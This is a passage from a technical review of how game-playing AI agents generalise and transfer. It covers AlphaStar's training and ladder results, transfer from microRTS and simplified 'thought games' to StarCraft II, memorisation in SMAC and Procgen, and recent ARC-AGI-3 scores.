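Without human data, AlphaStar rated below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418. At this scale, the agent learned very little from reinforcement learning alone, though much longer training might have changed that. The exploiters added a total of 284 points, which gives a predicted win rate of about 67% against the version without them.

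Plain self-play had a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and harder past opponents. But its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture, so an overall rating can fail to show that an agent has forgotten how to beat some earlier versions.

Removing the limit on how often AlphaStar could act lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have spent its training perfecting unit control instead of learning varied strategies.

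### Ninety games on the public ladder

AlphaStar then played anonymously against people on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Its ladder pairs players of similar strength, so even an excellent player loses regularly.

| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

These ratings put the final version in Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Thirty games per race is a small sample. If AlphaStar had the same chance of winning each game, 18 wins in 30 would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

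The team limited AlphaStar to 22 orders in any five seconds. It received a new observation of the game about every 370 milliseconds on average and reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds. Like human players, it got full details of enemy units only inside a movable camera window. It averaged 183 to 211 effective actions per minute, slightly above the human average, but its fastest bursts were slower than people's. It kept some advantages, such as the ability to select any group of units anywhere on the map.

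An earlier version had no such camera and could act more often. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, although Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype with a camera then lost to Komincz. According to The Escapist, the prototype tended to build an army of one unit type and move it as a single group, and Komincz exploited both tendencies.

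Blizzard changed the ladder's maps a few weeks before the 2019 test. The team did not retrain AlphaStar and tested it only on the four maps that appeared in both the old and new sets, so it faced new opponents but no new maps.

### Where people beat it

Huang and colleagues at Tencent examined AlphaStar's published matches for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds cannons beside the enemy base very early. They attribute this to AlphaStar rarely scouting to see what its opponent was planning.

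The Zerg agent also used few strategies. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counted the units in the agent's ladder games and found that it made only four types of fighting and support unit against other Zerg players. The LessWrong forum post *AlphaStar* (2019) argues that this also weakened the league's Terran and Protoss agents, because the Zerg agents relied on early attacks and the others had no practice against a Zerg player who survives to build a late-game army.

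A later exhibition match fits this explanation. A newer version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion and a Zerg player, in four of five games. In the game it lost, according to the replies to *AlphaStar*, its Terran agent kept building units suited to stopping an early attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them.

In another game, a Terran agent from the middle of training enclosed its new units with its own factories. Terran factories can fly, so the agent could have lifted one out of the way. Instead it destroyed a factory and began rebuilding it before the units could leave. The orders it needed were ordinary, but good players seldom trap their own army, so the network had probably had little practice at freeing one.

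In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), Dave Churchill, a developer of UAlbertaBot, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far. He also thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

### Cheaper versions

AlphaStar's training used 3,072 specialised processor cores and ran up to 192,000 matches at once. When Han and colleagues copied the method at about one-thirtieth of the training speed, their main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks. They suspected that their smaller league was not exploring enough.

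They made up for this in their own program, TStarBot-X, by using more human knowledge. They started some exploiters from imitation policies trained on particular strategies, such as attacking with workers, and wrote rules for a few important decisions, such as preparing for enemy aircraft. After 57 days of training and 25.7 million matches, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players. However, it trained only on Zerg against Zerg games on one map, played only Zerg in the tests, and had no camera limit.

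Huang and colleagues addressed the scouting problem in their program, ROA-Star. A component trained on human matches predicts the parts of the enemy base hidden by the fog of war, and the agent earns a reward when scouting improves the prediction. Some exploiters also practise one assigned build order at a time instead of searching freely.

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days on the same hardware, then tested both against all the saved players from both leagues. The AlphaStar copy won 70.2% of its games on average, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent.

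They also asked three professionals to play 20 games each against the finished ROA-Star and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led at first, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played. It won 10 games against each of two professionals and 12 against the third. The games were again Protoss against Protoss on one map.

A much smaller program gives some evidence of transfer to a stronger opponent. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports that an agent trained only against the "easy" built-in opponent was moderately effective against the "hard" one. The two opponents may play similarly, though, and the agent played on only one map.

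*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) drops practice matches and applies reinforcement learning to recordings of human play, which takes much less computing power than running a league. But the program can't try a strategy missing from the recordings and see what happens.

### Language models that read the game as text

Ma, Mi and colleagues wrote TextStarCraft II, software that turns the game into text, such as a list of resources, buildings and visible enemies (*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, 2024). A language model makes the strategic decisions from this text, not the screen. It replies with commands such as "build a gateway" or "attack the enemy base", and hand-written scripts choose the exact sites and control the units.

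Calling a language model at every step would be too slow, so the software shortens the description of each step and combines several descriptions into one summary. The model analyses the summary and returns a queue of commands, which the software carries out while it collects the next set of descriptions.

Nine models each played 20 games against the built-in opponent at level 5 of 10. Only GPT-4 Turbo, with 12 wins, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 11, won more than half. Ma and colleagues also report that models they fine-tuned for the game played about as well as people in Gold, the third-lowest of the ladder's seven leagues.

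The commercial models had no special training for TextStarCraft II, so their strategic choices must have come largely from what they had learned elsewhere and from their instructions. AlphaStar, by contrast, learned only from StarCraft matches. But the scripts also helped win the games, and comparing these results with those of the same scripts following a fixed build order would show how much the models added.

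Language models playing directly were still far below AlphaStar's level in Orak and Brood War Bench, the tests from 2025 and 2026 described earlier.

### New situations or familiar kinds of situation?

StarCraft states rarely repeat, so AlphaStar must have played most of its ladder games in exact states it had never seen. In this sense it did generalise. A reply to the LessWrong post makes a similar argument about Go, where AlphaZero's network plays at a professional level in new positions even without searching ahead.

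The other reading is that AlphaStar's training covered nearly every kind of situation that ladder players create. The recordings contained the strategies people use, and league training then pitted those strategies against one another on an enormous scale. A particular arrangement of zealots might be new, but the network would have been trained on thousands of similar fights.

These readings differ most on how AlphaStar would handle a strategy missing from both the recordings and the league. It should still respond reasonably if it generalises broadly, but do much worse if it depends on training coverage. Ladder results don't show which reading is right, because nobody withheld a strategy from training beforehand or measured how closely each ladder game resembled the training games.

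Vinyals and colleagues came closest to such a test with 17 strategies that they kept out of the league, including a cannon rush. They trained separate opponents to follow these strategies, and the main agents beat a growing share of these opponents as training went on. This shows some transfer to new opponents. But the opponents began from the same kind of imitation policy as the main agents, so the strategies were not necessarily new to AlphaStar. AlphaStar could also do well against the 17 overall and still lose to a cannon rush.

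The ladder is also a weak test for blind spots. A rating depends on the strategies opponents happen to choose, and few of these opponents could prepare because they didn't know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. The professionals' progress against ROA-Star suggests that this omission matters.

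The losses support the coverage explanation for whole strategies, while the wins show that AlphaStar copes well with new states inside a familiar strategy. A clearer test would be to remove every cannon rush from the recordings and the league, retrain the network, and see how it responds to the first one it faces.

None of these results concern transfer to another game. Vinyals and colleagues argue that their training methods could work in other multiplayer games, and imitation wherever enough human recordings exist, but this would mean reusing the algorithm and training new weights. Luo and colleagues class AlphaStar as a specialist in one game. Each StarCraft II race had its own network, and the team did not test whether the Terran network's weights would help a program learn Zerg.

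## Transfer experiments from small strategy games to larger ones

Few research groups can afford to train a program on the full game of StarCraft II, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. A cheaper approach is to train the program on a small strategy game and reuse what it learns in a larger one. Researchers have tried this mainly with the game microRTS and isolated fights from StarCraft.

microRTS, which Barriga Richards used under the name µRTS, is a stripped-down strategy game for research. Two players compete on a grid where each square can hold one unit, one building or one resource. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, and barracks produce light, heavy and ranged fighters. The rules are the same on a map of 8 by 8 squares as on one of 64 by 64, so a researcher can enlarge the game without changing anything else.

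A StarCraft combat scenario leaves out the economy and covers only micromanagement. Each side gets a fixed group of units, and the fight ends when one group is dead. Researchers can add units to make the fight larger or swap one type of unit for another.

### Counting the cost of the small game

To show that a small game helps, a researcher has to train programs for the same target task with and without it, at equal total cost. If one program practises for $n_s$ steps in the small game and $n_t$ steps in the large one, the fair comparison is with a fresh program that practises in the large game for

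$$n_s + n_t$$

steps. Many experiments give the fresh program only $n_t$ steps. This can show that the earlier experience was useful, but not that it was worth the time, since the fresh program might have done as well with the extra practice.

A step in a simple game may take far less computing time than a step in StarCraft II, in which case it is fairer to compare methods at equal computing time than at equal numbers of steps. If ten larger tasks reuse the same training in a small game, only a tenth of that training should count toward each task.

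### From one fight to another

Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018), in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, trained three Goliaths, Terran walking machines with long-range guns, to fight six zealots. The Goliaths won none of their first 1,400 practice fights, but after about 3,000 they won every test fight.

The researchers then copied the trained weights and had the Goliaths practise against 20 zerglings. These Goliaths won several fights at the start and reached a 100% win rate within 4,000 fights. Goliaths that learned from scratch didn't win until about the 1,800th fight, and their win rate was still below 60% after 4,000.

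This is good evidence that the earlier training helped, but the two programs didn't have equal practice. The program with the copied weights had 8,000 fights in total, including the 4,000 against zealots that produced those weights. The win rate against zealots had risen from zero to 100% in about 1,600 fights, so another 4,000 fights against zerglings might have closed the gap for the other program.

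Weights trained in one fight could be reused in another because the network's inputs and actions kept the same form. Each Goliath used the same small network, which received 93 numbers, including the unit's health, whether its weapon was ready, and how close its friends, enemies and obstacles were in each of eight directions. The number of inputs stays the same however many units take part. The unit could move in one of eight directions or attack the weakest enemy in range, and these nine actions apply in any fight.

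Shao and colleagues also trained marines on three progressively harder fights before the target fight. To prepare 20 marines for 30 zerglings, for example, they started with 10 marines against 12 zerglings. The trained program won 92.4% of its fights, but a simple script that always attacked the closest enemy won 87%. The researchers don't report results for a version trained only on the target fight, so it is unknown how much the easier fights helped.

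Without further training, the same program won 80.5% of fights between 40 marines and 60 zerglings, where it controlled twice as many units as it ever had before. This zero-shot result would be easier to interpret if Shao and colleagues had also tested the closest-enemy script there, since that script's win rate rose from 41% in their smaller target fight to 87% in the larger one.

In *Transfer Learning Between RTS Combat Scenarios Using Component-Action Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kelly and Churchill (2020) trained programs on StarCraft II fights between equal groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32 marines. They then tested each program on all four sizes without further training. The programs received the battlefield as a fixed-size image and gave orders by selecting points on it, so larger fights required no change to the network.

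The table shows scores over 1,000 fights, with a draw counting as half a win. All the learned programs in it trained for 300,000 steps. The last column gives the score of the best of four simple scripts for each size.

| Marines on each side | Trained with 4 marines | Trained at this size | Best script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.907 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.721 |
| 16 | 0.591 | 0.695 | 0.391 |
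| 32 | 0.329 | 0.332 | 0.116 |

In fights of 8 and 32 marines, the program trained with 4 marines did as well as one trained at the target size. Both had the same number of training steps, so the marine results come close to comparing them at equal total training.

Kelly and Churchill trained only three programs for each setting and kept the best, and the results varied widely. After 600,000 steps, the program trained with 16 marines scored 0.300 in the 16-marine fight, less than half the score of the program trained with 16 marines for 300,000 steps. The program trained with 4 marines for 600,000 steps scored 0.643 in the same fight. Some of the apparent success of transfer may therefore come from unlucky training runs at the target size.

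The programs had also learned fairly little. Most of them selected all their units and attacked, and some also grouped their units or aimed at damaged enemies. A script that attacked the weakest enemy beat every learned program in fights of 4 and 8 units, but it scored almost nothing in larger fights, where its units got in one another's way.

Kelly and Churchill then gave the marine programs control of stalkers, Protoss units with a longer range and a shield that enemies must break before damaging the unit's health. The program trained with 4 marines for 600,000 steps scored 0.525 with 4 stalkers a side and 0.386 with 32. A script that gave no orders scored 0.142 and 0.130, so some skill had carried over. But no program was trained on stalkers, so it is unknown how much better direct training would have been.

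### The thought game

Combat scenarios leave out the economy, but a small model of a whole match can include it. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020) wrote a very simple imitation of StarCraft II for a program to practise in. They called it a "thought game", after the model of a game that a player builds in their head.

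In the thought game, which has no map, the two bases lie on a line and an army marches from one towards the other a square at a time. Each turn represents nine seconds of the real game. When two armies meet, the software adds up the damage each side deals and removes the dead. Workers bring in a fixed amount of minerals per turn. The opponent has no economy and receives free marines, with more at higher difficulty levels.

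Liu and colleagues trained a network in the thought game with PPO, raising the difficulty whenever it won 95% of its matches. They then copied the weights and continued training in StarCraft II against level 7 of the built-in opponent. The program won about half its matches at first and soon nearly all of them. After further training against levels 8, 9 and 10, which cheat, it won 95%, 94% and 90% of its matches.

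Reaching a 99% win rate against level 7 took 1.08 hours on one machine. An earlier method from the same laboratory, by Pang and colleagues, took about 95 hours and 16 times as many steps. It differed in other ways too, including its two levels of networks and hand-designed rewards.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran a more direct comparison. They trained a fresh network in StarCraft II alone and gave it about ten extra minutes to match the time the other network had spent in the thought game. The network that had practised in the thought game learned faster. This comes close to comparing the two at equal total effort, but it leaves out the three days that three programmers and an expert spent writing the thought game. Liu and colleagues argue that such work is worthwhile if researchers repeat the training often. If it reduces a run from 24 hours to one, it saves time overall from the fourth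 run onwards.

They also estimate where the saving comes from. Suppose that a step in the thought game is $M$ times faster than one in StarCraft II, and that the last stage of training, which has to take place in the real game, needs $1/K$ of all the practice. If $T_1$ is the time needed to do everything in the real game, the new time is about

$$T_2 \approx \left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{K}\right) T_1.$$

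If the thought game is 100 times faster than StarCraft II and a tenth of the practice has to happen in StarCraft II, training takes about 11% of the original time. Speeding up the thought game further would hardly help, because nearly all of that time is spent in StarCraft II. Making the thought game a closer imitation of StarCraft II could help more if it reduced the practice needed in the real game.

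### When the larger game has more inputs and actions

In the basic experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the two games the same ten actions, such as "build a gateway", "produce a zealot" and "attack". In StarCraft II, a short sequence of commands carried out each action. The network's input was mostly totals that exist in both games, such as minerals and numbers of soldiers.

StarCraft II also includes information and actions that the thought game lacks, such as a minimap and a choice of which enemy base to attack. The old network has no inputs or outputs for these, so Liu and colleagues built a larger network, XfrNet, around it.

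The new information enters through separate branches and joins the old network after its first layer. If $o_1$ is the output of that layer, $o_2$ comes from the added numbers and $o_3$ comes from the minimap, the next layer receives

$$o = (1-w)\,o_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}w\,o_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w\,o_3.$$

The untrained branches get a weight $w$ of 0.2, which leaves 80% of the weight on what the old network has learned and keeps the branches from overwhelming it. At the output, the ten old actions keep their learned weights, and each new action starts with small random weights. Training then continues on the whole network. Keeping the old layers fixed worked less well because the two games differ too much.

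After 10,000 matches in StarCraft II, programs with XfrNet won between 96% and 98% of the time, depending on whether the new game added information, actions or both. Without XfrNet, the network had to start from scratch and won at most 1%. A few minutes of extra practice in the thought game can't explain a difference this large. XfrNet works because the old inputs and actions keep their meaning, and it doesn't work out which action in a new game corresponds to "build a gateway".

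### How faithful the small game has to be

Liu and colleagues expected that a thought game with more of StarCraft II's rules would be harder to learn but better preparation for the full game. They divided the rules into combat, logistics, production and resources, and built four versions of the thought game. The simplest included only combat, and each of the others added one more part. As predicted, the versions with more rules took longer to learn but made learning StarCraft II easier.

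The exact numbers in the rules mattered less. Changing unit damage in the thought game had little effect on later learning. A program seems to benefit from learning that it must build a gateway before a zealot, even if zealots deal too much damage in the thought game.

Liu and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate StarCraft II from recorded play, but programs that practised in these more detailed models did worse than those that practised in the thought game. The recordings came from random play, which seldom gets far enough to show what an army does. Collecting new recordings with the improved programs didn't solve the problem.

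The program that reached 90% played a restricted form of StarCraft II. It used only the first two Protoss fighting units, never built a second base, and trained with both bases in fixed places. When people played against an earlier version, Liu and colleagues asked them not to block the entrance to their base with buildings, because the program had never encountered that tactic. That version beat a novice 5–0 and a player in the Gold league 4–1.

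### Maps of different sizes

A larger map causes a more basic problem, because many networks accept only one size of input. Most of the microRTS programs here use a design called GridNet, which chooses an action for every square and ignores the actions for squares without a unit. The part that chooses actions works on a map of any size. But during training the network also estimates who is winning, and the part that does this usually has a fixed number of inputs.

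In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scale Flexibility in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Lemos, Vieira and colleagues (2024) removed this limit with spatial pyramid pooling, a method from image recognition. It divides the map into a fixed number of regions, such as 4 by 4, and summarises each one. Each region would cover 2 by 2 squares on an 8 by 8 map and 8 by 8 squares on a 32 by 32 map, so the rest of the network would receive 16 summaries in both cases.

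This let them train one generalist on maps of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 24 by 24 squares, changing the map every 100,000 steps. They compared it with three specialists that each trained on one map. Each program trained for 300 million steps, so the generalist had only about a third of them on each map. The table shows how the generalist did in 100 games against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 microRTS competition.

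| Map | Generalist compared with the specialist for that map |
|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 97 points against 70 |
| 16 × 16 | 39 points lower |
| 24 × 24 | 17 points lower |

All the programs then played on a 32 by 32 map that none of them had trained on. The generalist scored 53 points and the 24 by 24 specialist scored 65, so practice on a map of similar size helped more here than practice on a variety of sizes. All four maps had the same layout, so this tested only a change of scale.

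The generalist's lead on the smallest map may not mean much, because results there were unstable. When Lemos and colleagues chose the training maps at random instead of in order, the program lost all 100 games on the 8 by 8 map. They studied the problem further in Frozen Lake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. They used the same U-shaped path at six sizes and measured how differently the network represented matching points along it.

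The representations on the three largest maps were nearly identical, with distances of less than 4, while the representation on the 8 by 8 map was more than 51 from any other. A policy trained on the 8 by 8 map always reached the goal there but moved almost at random on a 16 by 16 map, whereas a policy trained on a 24 by 24 map stayed much the same on a 48 by 48 map. However, the 24 by 24 policy played poorly, often failing to reach the goal even on its own map.

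In *Master Multiple Real-Time Strategy Games with a Unified Learning Model*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit on even smaller microRTS maps. A program trained on a 6 by 6 map won more than 60% of its games there and on a 4 by 4 map, but far fewer on an 8 by 8 map. In recordings, it attacked purposefully on the 4 by 4 map but not on the 8 by 8 map.

Another program trained on all three maps and beat the test opponents on each. But Ling and colleagues had also added scripted players and an earlier copy of the program to its training opponents, so the improvement could have come from the maps, the opponents or both.

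### RAISocketAI and the need for fine-tuning

*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, the first deep reinforcement learning program to win the yearly microRTS competition. The program consists of seven networks and chooses one at the start of each match based on the map and the computer's speed.

Goodfriend first trained a base network on five small maps, where it eventually won 98% of its games. The same network won fewer than 10% on BWDistantResources, a 32 by 32 map. Goodfriend copied its weights and trained the copy on that map alone, and the copy then won more than 90%. Two other maps also needed their own copies, one because it was larger than the training maps and the other, a small map, because it had a wall of resources between the players.

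The units and rules were the same on every map, so the base network's low score means its policy depended on the layouts and distances it had trained on. The copied weights may still have been a useful starting point. Goodfriend says fine-tuning took much less time than training from random weights, but reports no direct comparison on BWDistantResources with the same amount of training.

This approach suited the competition because its organisers announced eight of the 12 maps beforehand and decided the winner on those eight alone. RAISocketAI won 72% of its games on them, more than any other entry. That result shows how well a program can prepare for known maps, but it is little evidence of how well one would play on maps it has never seen.

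Fine-tuning did not work well on the largest map, which is 64 by 64 squares. In later work, Goodfriend took a network trained on 16 by 16 maps and trained it for more than 100 million further steps, but it still won fewer than 20% of its games on the largest map. A game on this map lasts almost four times as long as one on BWDistantResources, so the result comes much later.

Goodfriend also trained a program to imitate strong scripted bots before using reinforcement learning. It had one network for each range of map sizes and none for a particular map, yet it won 88% of its games in a benchmark, the same as RAISocketAI. A separate network for every unusual map was therefore not essential. But the program had trained on the maps used in the test, so this doesn't show that it would do well on others.

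A neural network trained from only one starting position can struggle when it starts from another. *InnateCoder*, a system that learns strategies as short programs, played against neural networks on a 16 by 16 microRTS map. According to *InnateCoder* (2025), its programs could play from either side of the map, while the networks had trained for only one side.

### Predicting StarCraft II on a new map

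A program can also transfer its ability to predict what will happen next. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* presents StarWM, a language model that reads a text description of a match and a list of planned orders, then predicts what the player will see five seconds later. StarWM learned from recordings of Terran-against-Terran matches on one map, Flat64.

They then tested StarWM on another map, Flat128, against a weaker opponent and with no further training. The table compares StarWM with a method that copies the present state as its prediction. All four measures are errors, so lower is better.

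| Prediction | Flat64: copying | Flat64: StarWM | Flat128: copying | Flat128: StarWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Progress of construction and production | 24.81 | 0.43 | 26.16 | 0.35 |
| Positions of the player's own units and buildings | 8.37 | 3.46 | 5.29 | 2.55 |
| Positions of the enemy's units and buildings | 16.13 | 18.09 | 18.23 | 22.02 |

StarWM predicted the player's own side well on both maps. The rules set the same construction times on every map, so it makes sense that this knowledge carried over. StarWM was worse than the copying method at predicting the enemy's positions on the familiar map, and fell further behind on the new one. Those positions depend on decisions hidden by the fog of war.

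The test on Flat128 covered only five games and measured prediction but not play. The same scripted player produced the recordings on both maps, so StarWM might do less well with a player who moves an army differently.

The researchers tested StarWM's effect on play in Flat64, their main setting. A language model proposed orders, StarWM predicted the result, and the language model could then revise them. In one case, the language model proposed a building that raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that this would use up its minerals while it was still well below the limit, so the language model trained a worker instead. Against level 7 of the built-in opponent, a 32-billion-parameter model won 20% of its matches alone and 50% with this system.

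Such gains come partly from giving the model a second chance to decide. A smaller model won 0% of its matches alone, 5% when it could revise its orders without a prediction, and 20% with StarWM. Each figure is based on 20 matches, so the last two differ by three wins.

### What carried over and what did not

Basic control of units carried over most easily. When Shao and colleagues trained Goliaths from scratch, the fights were short at first because the Goliaths died quickly, then long because they learned to run away, then shorter again as they learned to attack. When the Goliaths started with weights from the earlier scenario, the length of the fights stayed fairly steady throughout training. They seem to have skipped the stage of learning how to move and shoot.

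The evidence about judging fights is less direct. Shao and colleagues and Kelly and Churchill copied networks that estimate the value of each action, which were good enough to choose sensible actions in fights of other sizes. Goodfriend suggests that fine-tuning was fast partly because the copied network could already estimate who was winning. Nobody in these experiments copied the estimates without the rest of the policy, so how much the estimates helped on their own is unknown.

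Economic habits transferred well from the thought game to StarCraft II. A program that had practised in the thought game already gathered resources, constructed buildings, produced soldiers and attacked, in that order. It still had to learn timing in StarCraft II, where it stopped keeping its soldiers at home and began to attack as soon as it had one soldier.

In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) tested whether one learned policy for controlling units can serve many strategies. In their microRTS program, a "strategist" scouts the opponent and issues commands about the economy, the kind of army to build, and how to use soldiers and workers. A single "executor" network then controls every unit. They compared this program with an ordinary network with the same basic architecture,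 amount of practice and training opponents.

The win rate rose from 55% to 97% against one strong opponent and from 1% to 34% against another. Neither program had trained against either opponent. The comparison is unusually fair, but it used a training map, so it shows transfer only to new opponents.

Leenders and colleagues also tested whether commands changed the executor's behavior. A command to build heavy fighters raised their share of new soldiers from 0% to 100%, and a command to grow the economy more than doubled the number of new workers. A command to attack barely changed where the army went, even though the executor had met that command's success criterion 79% of the time in training. The executor may have been attacking even without the command. The strategist could reuse the executor's production skills for different plans, but there is no such evidence for the executor's control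 of the army.

Plans that depended on map size transferred poorly. Goodfriend observes that attacking immediately with every available unit works well on all the announced maps except the largest, where building up an army first seems to work better. A program that has learned to rush on small maps therefore starts with the wrong plan on the largest one.

This could be negative transfer, but none of these experiments establishes it. Goodfriend didn't train the same network from scratch on the largest map for the same number of steps. Lemos and colleagues' generalist did worse than the 16 by 16 specialist, but it had also practised less on that map.

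The most striking failure was by one of Kelly and Churchill's programs, which had trained with 16 marines a side. With 4 stalkers a side it scored 0.008, less than the 0.142 scored by a player that gave no orders. But a player that gave random orders, much as an untrained network would, scored 0.000, so training hadn't made the program worse than an untrained network.

### One set of rules

Almost all these experiments kept the rules fixed. The "multiple" strategy games that Ling and colleagues write of mastering are microRTS maps that differ in size, starting positions and resources. A worker does the same job on each map. A program can therefore succeed on a new map by relying on facts about costs, speeds and damage that would be false in another game.

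In *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026), training on other maps improved a network's predictions on a new map, whether the network had little or much data from that map. The paper describes this as a change of environment within one game, not as evidence of transfer to other games or rule systems. It also notes that the network with earlier training had seen much more data, so the variety of maps may not explain the whole improvement.

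Kelly and Churchill's move from marines to stalkers comes closest to a change of rules, since the units' range and protection changed. But the program still used the same representation of the battlefield and the same commands, and the goal was still to destroy the enemy. If units could instead shoot only while standing next to a friendly unit, a policy of retreating one wounded unit at a time would leave that unit unable to shoot, and training on a thousand ordinary maps would not have prepared the program for this.

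Liu and colleagues applied the thought-game method outside StarCraft II, to the original StarCraft and to the control of a hydroelectric reservoir in Sichuan, and it sped up learning in both. Each time, they wrote a new simplified model and trained a new policy in it, so they reused the method but not the StarCraft II policy. They did the same within StarCraft II, building separate thought games for Zerg and Terran.

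## Tests on unseen levels and unseen rules

### StarCraft fights that did repeat

A program can do well in a StarCraft fight by memorising it if the fight always starts the same way. This happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small StarCraft II fights that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues released in 2019 for research on cooperation. On each map, both sides always had the same units in the same starting places. Each unit acts on what it can see, and the units must work as a team against the game's built-in opponent.

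In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested how much a unit needed to see. They trained policies that received little more than the time step, so each policy amounted to a fixed list of orders, such as "walk left for ten steps, then attack". These policies couldn't react to the enemy, but they still won a good share of their fights on many of the maps.

Ellis and colleagues then built a new version, SMACv2, which randomizes unit types and starting positions for each fight. The policies given only the time step did very badly on it. QMIX and MAPPO, two standard algorithms whose policies can see the battlefield, had won nearly every fight on most of the old maps. In SMACv2 they won roughly a third to three-quarters of fights with five units a side, depending on the race, and fewer when the enemy outnumbered them.

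The lower scores of QMIX and MAPPO reflect more than memorisation, because a policy that has to handle many mixtures of units has more to learn, and some random mixtures are bad for the player. The failure of the time-step policies is clearer evidence of memorisation, because a fixed list of orders can work only if the fights repeat.

### How many levels a program needs

OpenAI's CoinRun, from 2018, is a platform game with software-generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues used it to test memorisation by training networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then running them on new ones.

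The networks trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but only about two-thirds of new ones. The gap remained large until the training set reached about 4,000 levels, and it was still detectable at 16,000.

Luo and colleagues note that Procgen extended the test to 16 game-like environments. In most of them, programs did much better on their training levels than on new ones when the training set was small, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Adding levels sometimes raised the training score too, even though the program had less practice on each one.

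The Procgen team also trained programs on a fixed sequence of levels. Training scores rose as the programs got further along the sequence, but the programs did very badly on levels in random order. A program can therefore score increasingly well in a single fixed game while learning almost nothing that works elsewhere.

Like Ghosh and colleagues' robot zookeeper, these programs learned habits that worked best where they had trained. Adding random levels is one remedy, and *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) offers another. It has a language model write new levels as code and keeps the ones on which the current mixture of policies does worst. The model then writes a new policy for each of these levels. This concentrates training on the program's weaknesses, which random levels may seldom expose.

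### Atari modes

New Procgen levels keep the game's rules. Farebrother and colleagues also changed some of the rules by using the modes built into Atari cartridges. They trained a deep Q-network on the default mode of four games, then ran it in other modes without further training.

The results were poor. In a Freeway mode with heavier traffic, the network got the chicken across the road less than once per game on average. In another Freeway mode, its score rose at first but then fell as it kept training on the default mode.

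Farebrother and colleagues reduced the problem by using regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They penalised large weights and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. This improved scores in several new modes and made the network a better starting point for fine-tuning. So the network seems to have learned something useful for the new modes, even though it scored poorly in them.

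### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives the player an unfamiliar game with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. The player might steer a figure through a maze in one game and change the colours of tiles in another.

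Each game has several levels with the same rules but different layouts. The foundation has published 25 of the games and keeps the others for testing, so developers can't train models on them directly.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and explains it. For each level a program solves, the score is the number of actions in a human reference divided by the number the program took, squared and capped at 1.15. If the reference is 20 actions and the program takes 40, it earns a quarter of a point. Later levels count for more.

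General-purpose models have now essentially solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it did so in the more helpful of the two setups.

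The setups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official leaderboard results, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

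Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the higher score and notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after publishing its results. The harness clearly matters, but nothing in ARC Prize's description indicates that it gives the model the rules of a game. The model still has to work these out, and the harness preserves what it has found.

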